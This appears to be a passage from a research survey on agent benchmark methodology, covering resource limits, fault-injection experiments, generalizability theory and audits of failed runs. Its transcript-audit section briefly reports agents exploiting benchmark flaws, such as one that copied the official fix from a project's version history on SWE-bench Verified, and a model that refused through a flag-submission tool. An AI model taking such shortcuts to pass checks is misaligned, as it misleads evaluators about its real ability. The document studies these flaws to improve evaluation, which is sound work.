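Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed allocation, the floor, and a higher hard limit, the ceiling. The evaluator should choose the gap between them by experiment, making it wide enough to prevent most accidental kills while keeping the difference between scores at the floor and the ceiling within noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, this gives a ceiling of three times the floor. Until benchmarks settle on a standard, Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard differences of less than 3 points unless the settings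 are documented and matched.

One weakness of the rule is that noise depends on the number of runs. Suppose an evaluator runs 89 tasks five times at each setting, with a pass rate of around 60%. If the runs are independent, two settings must differ by about 6.4 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Even Anthropic's 6-point rise would count as noise, and the evaluator could remove the limit altogether under the rule. A safer approach would be to fix the largest acceptable difference in advance and do enough runs to rule out anything larger.

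The result also depends on which model the evaluator uses. Someone who calibrated the limits with Claude Sonnet 4.0 might conclude that they hardly matter, but GPT-5.2's score would contradict that. Buchanan and colleagues therefore oppose calibrating the limits to any particular set of agents and models. They use a feasibility floor, which requires that a known correct solution and the grading program both run reliably within the limits. When a task fails this check, they generally raise the limit to at least 1.5 times what the solution and grader need.

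A designer can apply this check before any agent attempts the task, whereas Anthropic's rule requires trial runs. But the check shows only that one solution fits. If the reference solution to a task like bn-fit-modify used only built-in tools, the task would pass the check even though an agent that installed the usual libraries would run out of memory. The designer would have to anticipate the heavier approach or discover it in a trial run.

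Evaluators also have to decide how to score runs that still hit a limit. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, counts out-of-memory kills and timeouts as the agent's failures. The evaluators don't score runs that end because a model service or other infrastructure failed, but continue or replace them. For eight agents, they recorded 768 scored runs and 345 interrupted ones. Anthropic, however, treated many out-of-memory kills as infrastructure errors. Counting them as the agent's failures is easier to defend in a test of program optimization, where careful use of a machine is close to the target skill.

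### Breaking tools on purpose

In a fault-injection experiment, the target skill is recovery from failure. The experimenter makes chosen tool calls fail by putting software between the agent and its tools.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a simple tool fault in *AgentCE-Bench*, where an agent fills gaps in a timetable by looking up courses and checking them against rules such as a cap on the total price. The software rejected each tool call at random, with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The experiment covered one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, and 54 timetables, each with a different combination of size and difficulty. Scores fell noticeably at a rejection rate of 0.1 and further at 0.3, especially on timetables with many gaps or many misleading options.

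In the benchmark's main experiment, this model took an average of 156 steps per task. If each step makes one call, a rejection rate of 0.1 produces about 16 rejections in a run of that length, and the chance of none is less than one in ten million. The model therefore had to recover from rejections repeatedly to complete any long timetable.

A rejected call in AgentCE-Bench may work on the next attempt, but other faults persist. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) has 6,800 tasks in simulated databases, search systems, file stores and calendars. Each task has a fixed plan of faults, so every agent faces the same conditions. The faults include timeouts, rate limits (caps on how often a program may call a service), refused authorization, misleading error messages and schema drift (changes in the arguments a tool expects). Agents also have limited steps, calls and retries.

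Sigdel and Baral tested three rule-based programs, none of them a language model, on 1,000 of the tasks. The simplest program never recovered from a fault. The other two, which could repair faulty arguments, recovered in about half of the tasks with timeouts and half of those with schema drift. Recovering from a fault evidently did little to help them complete the task. All three programs completed 25% of tasks overall, and on tasks with timeouts the simplest program succeeded 49.9% of the time and the others 50.2%.

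All three programs scored zero on tasks with rate limits or refused authorization. The programs may recover badly, or the tasks may leave no way to recover. *Bench2Robust* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by separating cases where a retry can work, where the agent must switch to another tool, and where recovery is impossible. Designers who want to measure recovery need to make this distinction when writing tasks, because a task that leaves no way to recover can at most test whether the agent admits that it failed.

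### Faults that agents notice and faults they miss

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, separated noticing a fault from recovering from it. Six models made 1,920 runs on 24 multi-step tasks from BFCL, in which agents manage simulated files, trades, bookings and vehicles. Some runs had no faults. In each of the others, the software was set to inject one fault, which could be a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed argument or a corrupted result, such as a number that was wrong by 20% to 60%. Kraishan excluded the runs in which the planned fault never occurred, leaving 1,694.

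A language model judged from the agent's words whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. A run counted as recovered if it left files, bookings and so on in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched in this way only 63.3% of the time, so that is the baseline for the recovery rates.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Ended in the same state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
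|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | about 0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Renamed argument | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Corrupted result | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

Agents noticed the three "loud" faults, which produced an error message, in 91.3% of runs, but noticed the "quiet" fault, a corrupted result, in only 58.8%. Asking two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Recovery from corrupted results appeared good partly because of how it was measured, since an agent can leave every file and booking in the right state and still report a wrong number to the user.

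Each of the three model families included one version that reasons at length before acting and one that doesn't. The reasoning versions detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both kinds recovered at about the same rate. Because the comparison covers only three pairs, these results may not hold for reasoning models in general.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found a similar weakness with real files, databases and a local web server. They ran four agents 2,100 times on 30 tasks with nine kinds of fault. Every task had an alternative route to the answer. The share of correct answers ranged from 19% for Llama-3.1-8B to 68% for DeepSeek-V4. When the system refused permission to read a file, agents found the correct answer in only 6.6% of runs, but in 78% they reported the failure or gave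 no answer. When a tool returned incomplete data without an error, 38% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. One agent received half of the rows, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

### The same fault in an ordinary evaluation

A timeout is a characteristic feature of a test of error recovery, but an additional demand in a test of statistics or programming. Some evaluations fall in between, such as MCP-Atlas. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes it as a benchmark that uses live services, where rate limits and mismatched arguments occur without anyone injecting them.

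Recovery tests can also help evaluators decide which faults to remove from other evaluations. The PADI manual allows a designer to leave an additional demand in a task if the test-takers are known to have enough of the skill it requires. Kraishan's results suggest that many agents can handle a single timeout, so an occasional one may do little harm. The results don't suggest the same about a missing tool, and AgentCE-Bench shows that even temporary faults lower scores when they keep recurring. Since agents differ so much, an evaluator would need evidence about the particular model and scaffold before leaving a fault in.

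Faults that produce wrong output without an error are harder to deal with than crashes. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) tested five agents on 120 scenarios covering 12 kinds of fault. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest 77, and the failures usually came from agents confidently using wrong tool outputs, not from crashes. In an ordinary evaluation, the evaluator can count killed containers by their error codes, but if a database tool returns only half of its rows and no error code, the wrong total looks like the agent's own mistake and is missing from any count of infrastructure errors. Evaluators can check for such faults before testing any agent by running the tools on data with known correct outputs.

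## Statistical analyses of scores across models and scaffolds

Controlled experiments are expensive, and few evaluators can repeat them for every scaffold, time limit and tool format. But public leaderboards already contain results for many models in several scaffolds. Statistical analysis of these results can show how much a ranking would change with different tasks or a different scaffold, even when nobody knows which extra demand lowered which score.

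### Generalizability theory

Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus a single random error. Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced generalizability theory in 1963 to split that error by source.

*An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains the theory with an invented writing test. Each person writes essays on several prompts, and several raters score every essay. The people are the objects of measurement, meaning what the tester wants to compare. The prompts and raters are facets, meaning conditions of measurement that the tester could have chosen differently. A person's universe score is the average they would get over all the prompts and raters the tester considers acceptable.

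In the example, universe scores have a variance of 0.25. Some people do better on some prompts than on others, which adds a variance of 0.15. Raters disagree about which people write best, which adds 0.04, and the unexplained remainder is 0.12. Averaging over three prompts and two raters divides these last three amounts by 3, 2 and 6, leaving an error variance of about 0.09. The reliability of the ranking is the universe-score variance as a share of the total variance, 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74.

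If there is a pass mark, the difficulty of the prompts and the strictness of the raters also matter. They affect everyone equally, so they don't change the ranking, but they can push a person below the mark. Including them raises the error to 0.12 and lowers the reliability to 0.68.

The same calculation can help a tester plan. In this example, adding prompts reduces the error faster than adding raters, because prompts cause more of the variation.

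### Applying the theory to agents

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. Its main results are for the nine benchmarks that come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). HAL covers 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting a model separately at each level of reasoning effort. The models are the objects of measurement, and tasks and scaffolds are the facets.

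Each run either succeeds or fails, so the researchers modeled the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). For each benchmark, they wrote the log-odds as a baseline plus effects for the task, the model, the scaffold and each pair of these. They estimated the variance of each effect with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each variance and can handle the many model-scaffold pairs that nobody has run.

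With *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is:

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/*t* + V(model × scaffold)/*s* + V(rest)/(*t* × *s*)]

V stands for variance. V(model) is the variance of the differences between models that persist across tasks and scaffolds. A reliability of 1 means that the evaluation reproduces these differences perfectly, and 0 means that it conveys nothing about them. The formula leaves out several effects that can still change a model's score:

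| Source of variation | Example | Can change a ranking of models | Can change a model's absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One task is hard for every model | No | Yes |
| Scaffold | A scaffold stops every model too early | No | Yes |
| Task × scaffold | A scaffold lacks the browser that some tasks need | No | Yes |
| Model × task | A model is unusually good at some tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Model × scaffold | A model often malforms one scaffold's tool calls | Yes | Yes |
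| Rest | A lucky run | Yes | Yes |

The "no" entries assume that every model attempts the same tasks in the same scaffolds. If one model runs only in a good scaffold and another only in a poor one, the difference between the scaffolds affects the models' ranking too.

Adding tasks reduces only the variance terms that contain *t*. Suppose the variance between models is 1 and the model-scaffold variance is 0.5. With one scaffold and unlimited tasks, the reliability is at most 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. With two scaffolds, the limit rises to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.80.

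The difference also matters with an ordinary number of runs. Suppose the model-task variance is 1 and the remaining variance is 3.29, its value in a logistic model. An evaluation with 50 tasks in one scaffold then has a reliability of 0.63. Doubling the number of runs raises the reliability to only 0.65 if the new runs use 50 more tasks, but to 0.77 if they repeat the original 50 in a second scaffold.

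### Results for nine benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues calculated the reliability of rankings of models and of rankings of fixed systems, each a particular model in a particular scaffold.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | Reliability for models with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
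| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| tau-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems, so a company choosing among finished agents can trust their rankings to hold on similar tasks. Reliability is much lower for models, from 0.148 to 0.841, because an advantage that a model has in only one scaffold counts as error.

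Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability for models most on tau-bench Airline, by 0.097. The gain would be 0.005 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites and already has 300 tasks.

The published variance estimates match these reliabilities only if each model runs in a single scaffold. Under that assumption, adding unlimited tasks would raise GAIA's reliability by only 0.007, to a limit of 0.325. Testing every model in two scaffolds would raise that limit to about 0.49.

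The researchers also measured inter-scaffold reliability, which is how closely the results from two scaffolds agree for the same models on the same tasks, much like the agreement between two raters of the same essays. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). These two intervals are wide but don't overlap, so the scaffold evidently matters more on some benchmarks than on others.

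A scaffold can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its overall score much. Across the nine benchmarks, there was an 84% probability that success on particular tasks depended more on the scaffold than on the model. GLM-5.3 solved different tasks in two scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro V2, which may have been an effect of the scaffolds but could also have been luck.

Combining benchmarks is another way to reduce the effect of irrelevant demands, because a quirk of one benchmark counts for less in an average over nine. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability for models from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their combined estimates also agreed better than simple average scores did with rankings from four outside benchmarks, but three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models. A combined ranking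 measures general agent ability, so it can't replace evidence about a particular skill, such as finding security flaws.

### Luck and systematic failure

The "rest" in Hardy and colleagues' formula includes luck, but their data contain too few repeated runs to measure luck separately. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured it in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). They ran three models in two scaffolds, at two settings each, ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 transcripts.

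With everything held the same, the gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation remained even at a temperature of zero, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced identical text for 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

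Repeating the evaluation reduces this kind of error. The researchers calculate that, at a typical level of variation, an evaluator needs about 9 runs of each agent to detect a 2-point difference reliably and 36 runs to detect a 1-point difference.

Repeating runs does not remove differences between scaffolds, which can be far larger than the variation between runs. Averaged over ten runs, Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in a minimal scaffold called nano-agent but 34.9% in R2E-Gym, which has more features. DeepSWE-preview, which its developers had trained in R2E-Gym, scored 31.4% in nano-agent and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. An evaluator who used only R2E-Gym would conclude that the two models were about equally good, and more runs would make that conclusion look more certain.

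Results like these are a problem for simpler statistical models. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict the log-odds of success by adding the model's ability to the scaffold's ability and subtracting the task's difficulty. This lets them predict results for new combinations of known models and scaffolds. But under this formula, a change of scaffold shifts every model's log-odds equally, whereas moving from nano-agent to R2E-Gym lowered Devstral-2's overall log-odds by 1.2 and raised DeepSWE-preview's by 0.1.

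Luck and systematic failure can also occur together. At temperature zero in R2E-Gym, Devstral-2 solved 35.4% of tasks per attempt but solved about 60% at least once in five attempts, so it could solve many of the tasks it usually failed. Malformed tool calls could produce this pattern, because a given model and scaffold would make them at a stable rate, but luck may determine which runs contain a fatal one. Bjarnason and colleagues did not determine what caused Devstral-2's failures.

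### Rankings and capability thresholds

Irrelevant demands are more likely to change whether a model reaches a capability level than how it ranks against other models. Suppose a level starts at 65%. Model A scores 72% and model B 60% in one scaffold, and both score 10 points lower in another. Model A ranks higher in both scaffolds but reaches the level only in the first.

For absolute scores, the error used to calculate reliability therefore also includes the effects of the task, the scaffold and their combination. In the example with a model variance of 1 and a model-scaffold variance of 0.5, suppose the variance between scaffolds is also 1. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of the ranking is still 0.67 with one scaffold and 0.80 with two, but the reliability of absolute scores is 0.40 with one and 0.57 with two.

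Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks. On several, the reliability of absolute scores stayed near zero even as they added tasks to the calculation. They conclude that these benchmarks can't support reliable absolute scores for models.

That conclusion is too pessimistic for some thresholds, because it depends on the assumption that the tasks are a random sample from a larger set. If an evaluator defines a level as 30 successes on a particular set of 50 tasks and always uses those tasks, their difficulty is part of the definition and not a source of error. The scaffold is still a source of error unless the definition specifies it too.

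Even a perfectly reliable universe score is too low for a safety threshold based on what METR calls reachable capability, because it averages over good and bad scaffolds. Devstral-2 averages 49.2% over the two scaffolds but solves 63.5% of the tasks with nano-agent.

### Missing scaffolds and hidden causes

These estimates are based on very few scaffolds. Six of the nine HAL benchmarks have two and the others have three, usually a general-purpose scaffold and one or two built for the benchmark. Many models ran in only one scaffold. On USACO, just one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds, and on SWE-bench Verified Mini, two did. The estimates of how models and scaffolds interact on these benchmarks therefore depend heavily on the statistical assumptions.

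Reliability also depends on which models are compared, as the variance shares in MedicalHarness did. If all the models are about equally good, V(model) is small, so reliability is low even if the tasks and scaffolds are excellent.

An irrelevant demand that every scaffold shares causes a more serious error. Suppose two models are equally good at programming, but every scaffold requires JSON tool calls and one model often gets them wrong. That model will score lower in every scaffold, so the analysis will count the gap as a real difference between the models. The shared fault can even raise the calculated reliability because, as Messick pointed out, irrelevant variance can be reliable. Hardy and colleagues themselves caution that a benchmark can be reliable but invalid.

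An analysis can detect and measure a scaffold effect without identifying its cause. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds. The scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in results, but DeepSeek V3.2's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, varied by 47.5 points across the four setups. Effects in opposite directions had partly canceled out. For example, map-reduce, a scaffold that divides a prompt among several copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered scores on TruthfulQA by 19 points on average but raised them by 7 on a test of unnecessary refusals.

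Gringras found a likely cause, which the variance shares did not show, by examining the copies' inputs. Map-reduce had often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing the questions on. Of 150 prompts checked, 75 contained answer options, but at most five of the copies' inputs at each position in the scaffold did. The copies therefore answered open-ended questions, and a final step turned their replies into a choice.

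A statistical model can separate a particular cause from ability if the analyst has measured that cause. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, separates language models' size from their ability, using leaderboard scores from ordinary benchmarks rather than agent runs. Factor analysis, psychologists' usual method, explains correlations between scores in terms of a few underlying abilities. Applied to language models, it tends to produce one dominant "ability" that mostly reflects their size. In Kearns's statistical model, size influences several abilities, and those abilities and measurement error together determine the scores. This model predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size but ignore measurement error.

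Kearns could include model size because each model's parameter count was known. An evaluator of agents could try including the rate of malformed tool calls or out-of-memory kills, but would first have to suspect that these mattered and record them for every run. The HAL data that Hardy and colleagues analyzed contain only each run's task, model and scaffold, and whether it succeeded.

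## Audits of failed runs

Leaderboard data can show that a model does worse in one scaffold than in another, but it seldom shows why. The reason may be in the transcripts, where a reader can usually tell a wrong answer from a right one that the grading program rejected.

Auditors read a sample of the failed runs, because a large evaluation produces far more text than anyone can read. For each run, they first check whether the agent really failed and whether it could have succeeded. If both are true, they assign a cause. They work in this order because most long runs contain some mistake, so an auditor who starts by looking for a cause will probably find one, even if the agent completed the task and the grading program was wrong.

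### Wrong verdicts on five computer-use benchmarks

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The agents used websites and desktop programs through the screen, much as a person would. The researchers drew the runs at random from published transcripts instead of running agents themselves, and balanced the sample across agents or applications.

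Each failure got one of four labels. A failure was genuine if the agent had not done the task and a human grader would also have failed it. The other three labels were for correct work that the grading program had rejected, broken tasks that nobody could have completed as they stood, and failures that could not be classified from the transcript.

Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, labeled every run from its text and screenshots. Two groups of people then labeled 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the judges disagreed about the verdict or the cause. Neither group saw the judges' labels or the other group's. A majority vote settled the remaining disputes. For the other 46 runs, the researchers kept the label that both judges had chosen.

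Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%) were wrong. In 16 runs (10.7%) the grading program had rejected correct work, and in 7 (4.7%) the task was broken. Another 5 verdicts were unclear, and the remaining 122 were genuine failures.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Runs | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
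| WebArena | Self-hosted websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Websites, with tasks that depend on images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Office workflows in the program ServiceNow | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | Questions about the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. WebArena grades answers too strictly. In one run, the agent had to identify which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five but still failed. AssistantBench sends agents to live websites, where they ran into broken search engines and CAPTCHAs, puzzles that block automated visitors.

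One of OSWorld's broken tasks required the agent to report the computer's battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery data to read. A designer could have found this by trying the task once before release. The same check would not have caught a search engine that stopped working later, and a grading program will reject any valid solution its designer did not think of.

The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. The 95% interval for WebArena's error rate is about 10% to 42%, and WorkArena's zero errors in 24 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

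### Causes of the genuine failures

For each of the 122 genuine failures, the raters looked for the earliest mistake that made the run fail.

| Cause | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had no effect | 36 | 29.5% |
| Repeating a plan without finding an alternative | 20 | 16.4% |
| Violating the task's instructions | 18 | 14.8% |
| Choosing the wrong button or place on the screen | 9 | 7.4% |
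| Stopping too early | 8 | 6.6% |
| Invalid tool arguments, or an action the interface does not offer | 6 | 4.9% |
| Relying on a feature that does not exist | 5 | 4.1% |
| Checking the result wrongly or not at all | 4 | 3.3% |
| Losing information from earlier steps | 2 | 1.6% |
| Something else | 6 | 4.9% |
| Raters could not settle on a cause | 8 | 6.6% |

In one run from the largest group, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

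Tool-call format and context length, which are often suspected when agents fail, account for few of these failures. At most six runs failed because of a malformed call and two because the agent lost earlier information. Grading errors were more common, with 16 wrong verdicts from the grading programs. The table can't show how many failures a better scaffold would have prevented, because each transcript only records a run with the scaffold the agent had.

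The causes are also less certain than the verdicts. The two AI judges' agreement, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.71 on the verdicts but only 0.41 on the causes. The verdicts still varied with who reviewed them. On the 104 runs that everyone labeled, which were harder than average, one AI judge considered 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one group of people considered 20.2% wrong.

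Screenshots also helped the judges detect correct work that had been rejected. Without them, the number of runs in which GPT-5.5 detected such work fell from 14 to 8, and the number for Claude fell from 10 to 6. An audit that uses only text may therefore miss many of these errors.

### From shares of failures to points of score

The 15.3% is a share of failures, so it does not mean that scores are 15 points too low. Suppose a benchmark reports a 40% pass rate and its failures contain the same proportion of errors as this sample. Of every 100 runs, 60 failed. The agent did the work correctly in 10.7% of those, or 6.4 runs, so the pass rate should be at least 46.4%.

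Broken tasks make up another 4.7% of the failures, or 2.8 of every 100 runs. Nobody knows whether the agent would have passed working versions of these tasks. Counting them as failures leaves the pass rate at 46.4%, counting them as passes gives 49.2%, and excluding them gives 46.4/97.2, or 47.7%. If both the broken tasks and the unclear runs were counted as passes, the rate could reach 51.2%.

The correction in points is the share of wrong failures multiplied by the failure rate. If that share stayed constant, rejected correct work would add 9.6 points at a pass rate of 10% and only 1.1 points at 90%. But the share probably rises as agents improve, because genuine failures become rarer while the broken tasks remain. If 5 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible, they make up 8% of the failures of an agent that passes 40 tasks, and half of the failures of one that passes 90.

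Dong and colleagues audited only failures, and such an audit can only raise a score. If 16% of the 40 recorded passes were undeserved, removing them would lower the score by 6.4 points and exactly cancel the correction for rejected work. METR had the same problem when it excluded tasks after reading only failed runs.

### Automated scanners

Reading 150 transcripts takes a lot of work, and some evaluations produce thousands. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Jeff Mohl, Nelson Gardner-Challis and colleagues tested whether AI models can do the first reading. They wrote instructions for scanners, language models that read one transcript at a time and look for a particular flaw. They took the flaws from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a published list of quality criteria.

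Two of the four flaws make a task easier for irrelevant reasons. Ground truth access lets the agent find the answer without doing the work, and guessing vulnerability lets it pass by guessing. The other two make a task harder. Tool failure means a required tool or service does not work, and answer format ambiguity means the instructions do not say what form the answer should take.

The researchers refined the scanners' instructions on one set of transcripts, then ran the scanners on another set without changing the instructions further. People graded 742 test transcripts, divided among the four flaws, from 0 (no evidence) to 3 (a flaw that affects whether the agent passes). A grade of 2 or more counted as a flaw. Many of these transcripts were chosen because the scanners had flagged them, so the researchers reweighted the results to correct for that selection.

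| Flaw | Real cases found by GPT-5.4 | Found by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Found by at least one | Correct flags, if either model may flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth access | 70% | 42% | 75% | 37% |
| Answer format ambiguity | 25% | 45% | 61% | 30% |
| Guessing vulnerability | 93% | 44% | 93% | 58% |
| Tool failure | 74% | 17% | 78% | 15% |

Even together, the two scanners missed 39% of the ambiguous formats and 22% of the tool failures. The figures for tool failures are especially uncertain because people confirmed only ten. The true miss rates may also be higher, since the human graders could see what the scanners had written and may have missed the same problems.

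Most flags for tool failures were false alarms, partly because tool failures are rare. If 30 of 1,000 transcripts contained one, GPT-5.4 would find about 22 of them. It also wrongly flags 11% of transcripts without a tool failure, which would be about 107 of the other 970. Only about one flag in six would be right, so a person has to check every flag.

Some false alarms came from not knowing what the benchmark was for. CORE-Bench leaves out the necessary Python packages on purpose, because setting up the software is part of reproducing a paper. The resulting error messages don't show that the omission is deliberate. GPT-5.4 often reported these errors as tool failures, while Claude recognized them as part of the task.

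The scanners still found real problems. Some CORE-Bench tasks require the agent to run an analysis and read a label off the resulting graph, but the label is also in the plotting code. In another task, the expected answer was "blue", and the grading program would reject "light blue". On SWE-bench Verified, an agent found the official fix in the project's version history and copied it, including the comments.

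An audit that finds no flaws is harder to interpret. If a fraction *r* of transcripts contain a flaw and a reader notices a fraction *s* of flaws, the chance of finding none in *n* transcripts is (1 − *rs*)ⁿ. For a flaw in 5% of transcripts, a reader who notices 80% of cases needs about 75 transcripts to bring that chance below 5%. A scanner that detects half of cases needs about 120. So if the reader finds no flaw in 75 transcripts, this shows only that the flaw probably affects fewer than 5% of runs, and 5% can be enough to determine whether a model reaches a capability level.

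Some flaws are not visible in a transcript. While developing the scanners, Mohl and colleagues gave models the correct solutions in hidden instructions. The transcripts rarely made this obvious, and sometimes the models ignored the solutions, tried to solve the problems themselves and failed.

### A model that refused through the submission tool

In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute describes a review of 6,390 transcripts from its cybersecurity tests. Nine models each made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks, in which the agent must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Staff read some failed runs, then measured the length and makeup of all the transcripts. They also used keywords and a language model to search a subset for particular statements, such as refusals.

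One model, which the institute calls B4, had a cluster of unusually long transcripts. In about 30% of its attempts, nearly every message was a variant of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually sent this message through the tool for submitting flags, so the software treated each refusal as a wrong answer and let the model continue. B4 used this tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

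The pass rate alone may have understated B4's skill. If none of the attempts in which B4 refused succeeded, refusals could have lowered its pass rate per attempt by 0 to 30 percentage points. The institute could not narrow this range because the transcripts don't show whether B4 would have solved the tasks if it had tried.

METR's guidelines class refusals as spurious failures, though a company choosing a model for its security team would want them to count.

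The review also found almost no errors in parsing tool calls. But three older models from the same developer made a tool call in fewer than 75% of their messages. In their other messages, they often summarized their progress, asked for help or declared the task impossible, and the scaffold told them to continue. An evaluator who had listed correct tool-call syntax as an additional skill would have found nothing wrong and might have missed that the models often didn't call a tool.

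### When labels are not causes

Audits often report how many failures contain a problem, which is easy to mistake for how many the problem caused. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) used a language model to label 1,634 transcripts from three of the leaderboard's benchmarks. The agent met an environmental barrier, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. On AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the final answer violated an explicit instruction in over 60% of failures.

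These shares can overlap, and neither measures how many agents would have passed without the problem. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, for example, agents almost never finished a run without a failed tool call, even when they succeeded. A problem that occurs in nearly every run can't explain why some runs pass and others fail, unless agents differ in how well they recover. On each benchmark the researchers examined, runs in which the agent corrected a failed call or a missed instruction were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed.

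Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend comparing how often a problem occurs in successful and failed runs. Suppose the browser crashed in 40 of 100 failed runs and 10 of 100 successful ones. Agents then succeeded in 20% of runs with a crash (10 of 50) and 60% of runs without one (90 of 150). The difference suggests that crashes contribute to failure but doesn't prove it, since hard tasks may take longer and give the browser more time to crash. They advise against causal claims unless researchers run an experiment or find something close to one.

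Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE-Claw*, provide an extreme case of overlapping labels. They tested 11 models on 40 personal-assistant tasks with real calendars, email and notes, and gave each failed run as many labels as applied:

| Label | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Tool failure | 95.4% |
| Invalid format | 75.0% |
| Choosing or reconciling sources wrongly | 69.7% |
| Verification failure | 59.2% |
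| Missing information | 52.6% |
| Incomplete execution | 49.3% |
| Spurious output | 44.1% |

The shares add up to 445%, so the average failed run had between four and five labels. Only 4.6% of failures lacked the label "tool failure", so at most 4.6% had "invalid format" as their only label. Fixing the format would therefore not necessarily rescue the three quarters of failed runs labelled "invalid format".

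"Tool failure" is also misleading. Liang and colleagues use it when the agent omits, misplaces or only partly completes an entry in an application such as the calendar, not when a tool is broken. Since the tasks consist largely of making such entries, the label often just means that the agent failed. One mistake can also receive several labels. For example, an agent that trusts the wrong email about a meeting will also put the wrong time in the calendar.

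A small experiment in the same paper shows that the 95.4% figure is of little use for identifying causes. The researchers changed the tasks so that agents described their calendar entries and other updates in text instead of making them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose from 59.8 to 66.7 out of 100, and Qwen3.5-Plus's rose from 59.7 to 64.6. These gains are modest, given that the change removed the step that nearly every failed run had got wrong. The main results rest on one run per task, so chance could have made the gains look larger or smaller than they really are.

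Liang and colleagues conclude that the text version overestimates agents' abilities, because real assistants have to change real calendars. But the text version might be the better test of whether a model can sort out conflicting emails.

### Who is to blame for a malformed tool call

Auditors also disagree about malformed tool calls, because whether such a call counts as a relevant failure depends on the claim being tested. Mohl et al. and Dong et al. both attribute malformed calls to the agent, while METR's guidelines classify simple formatting errors as spurious.

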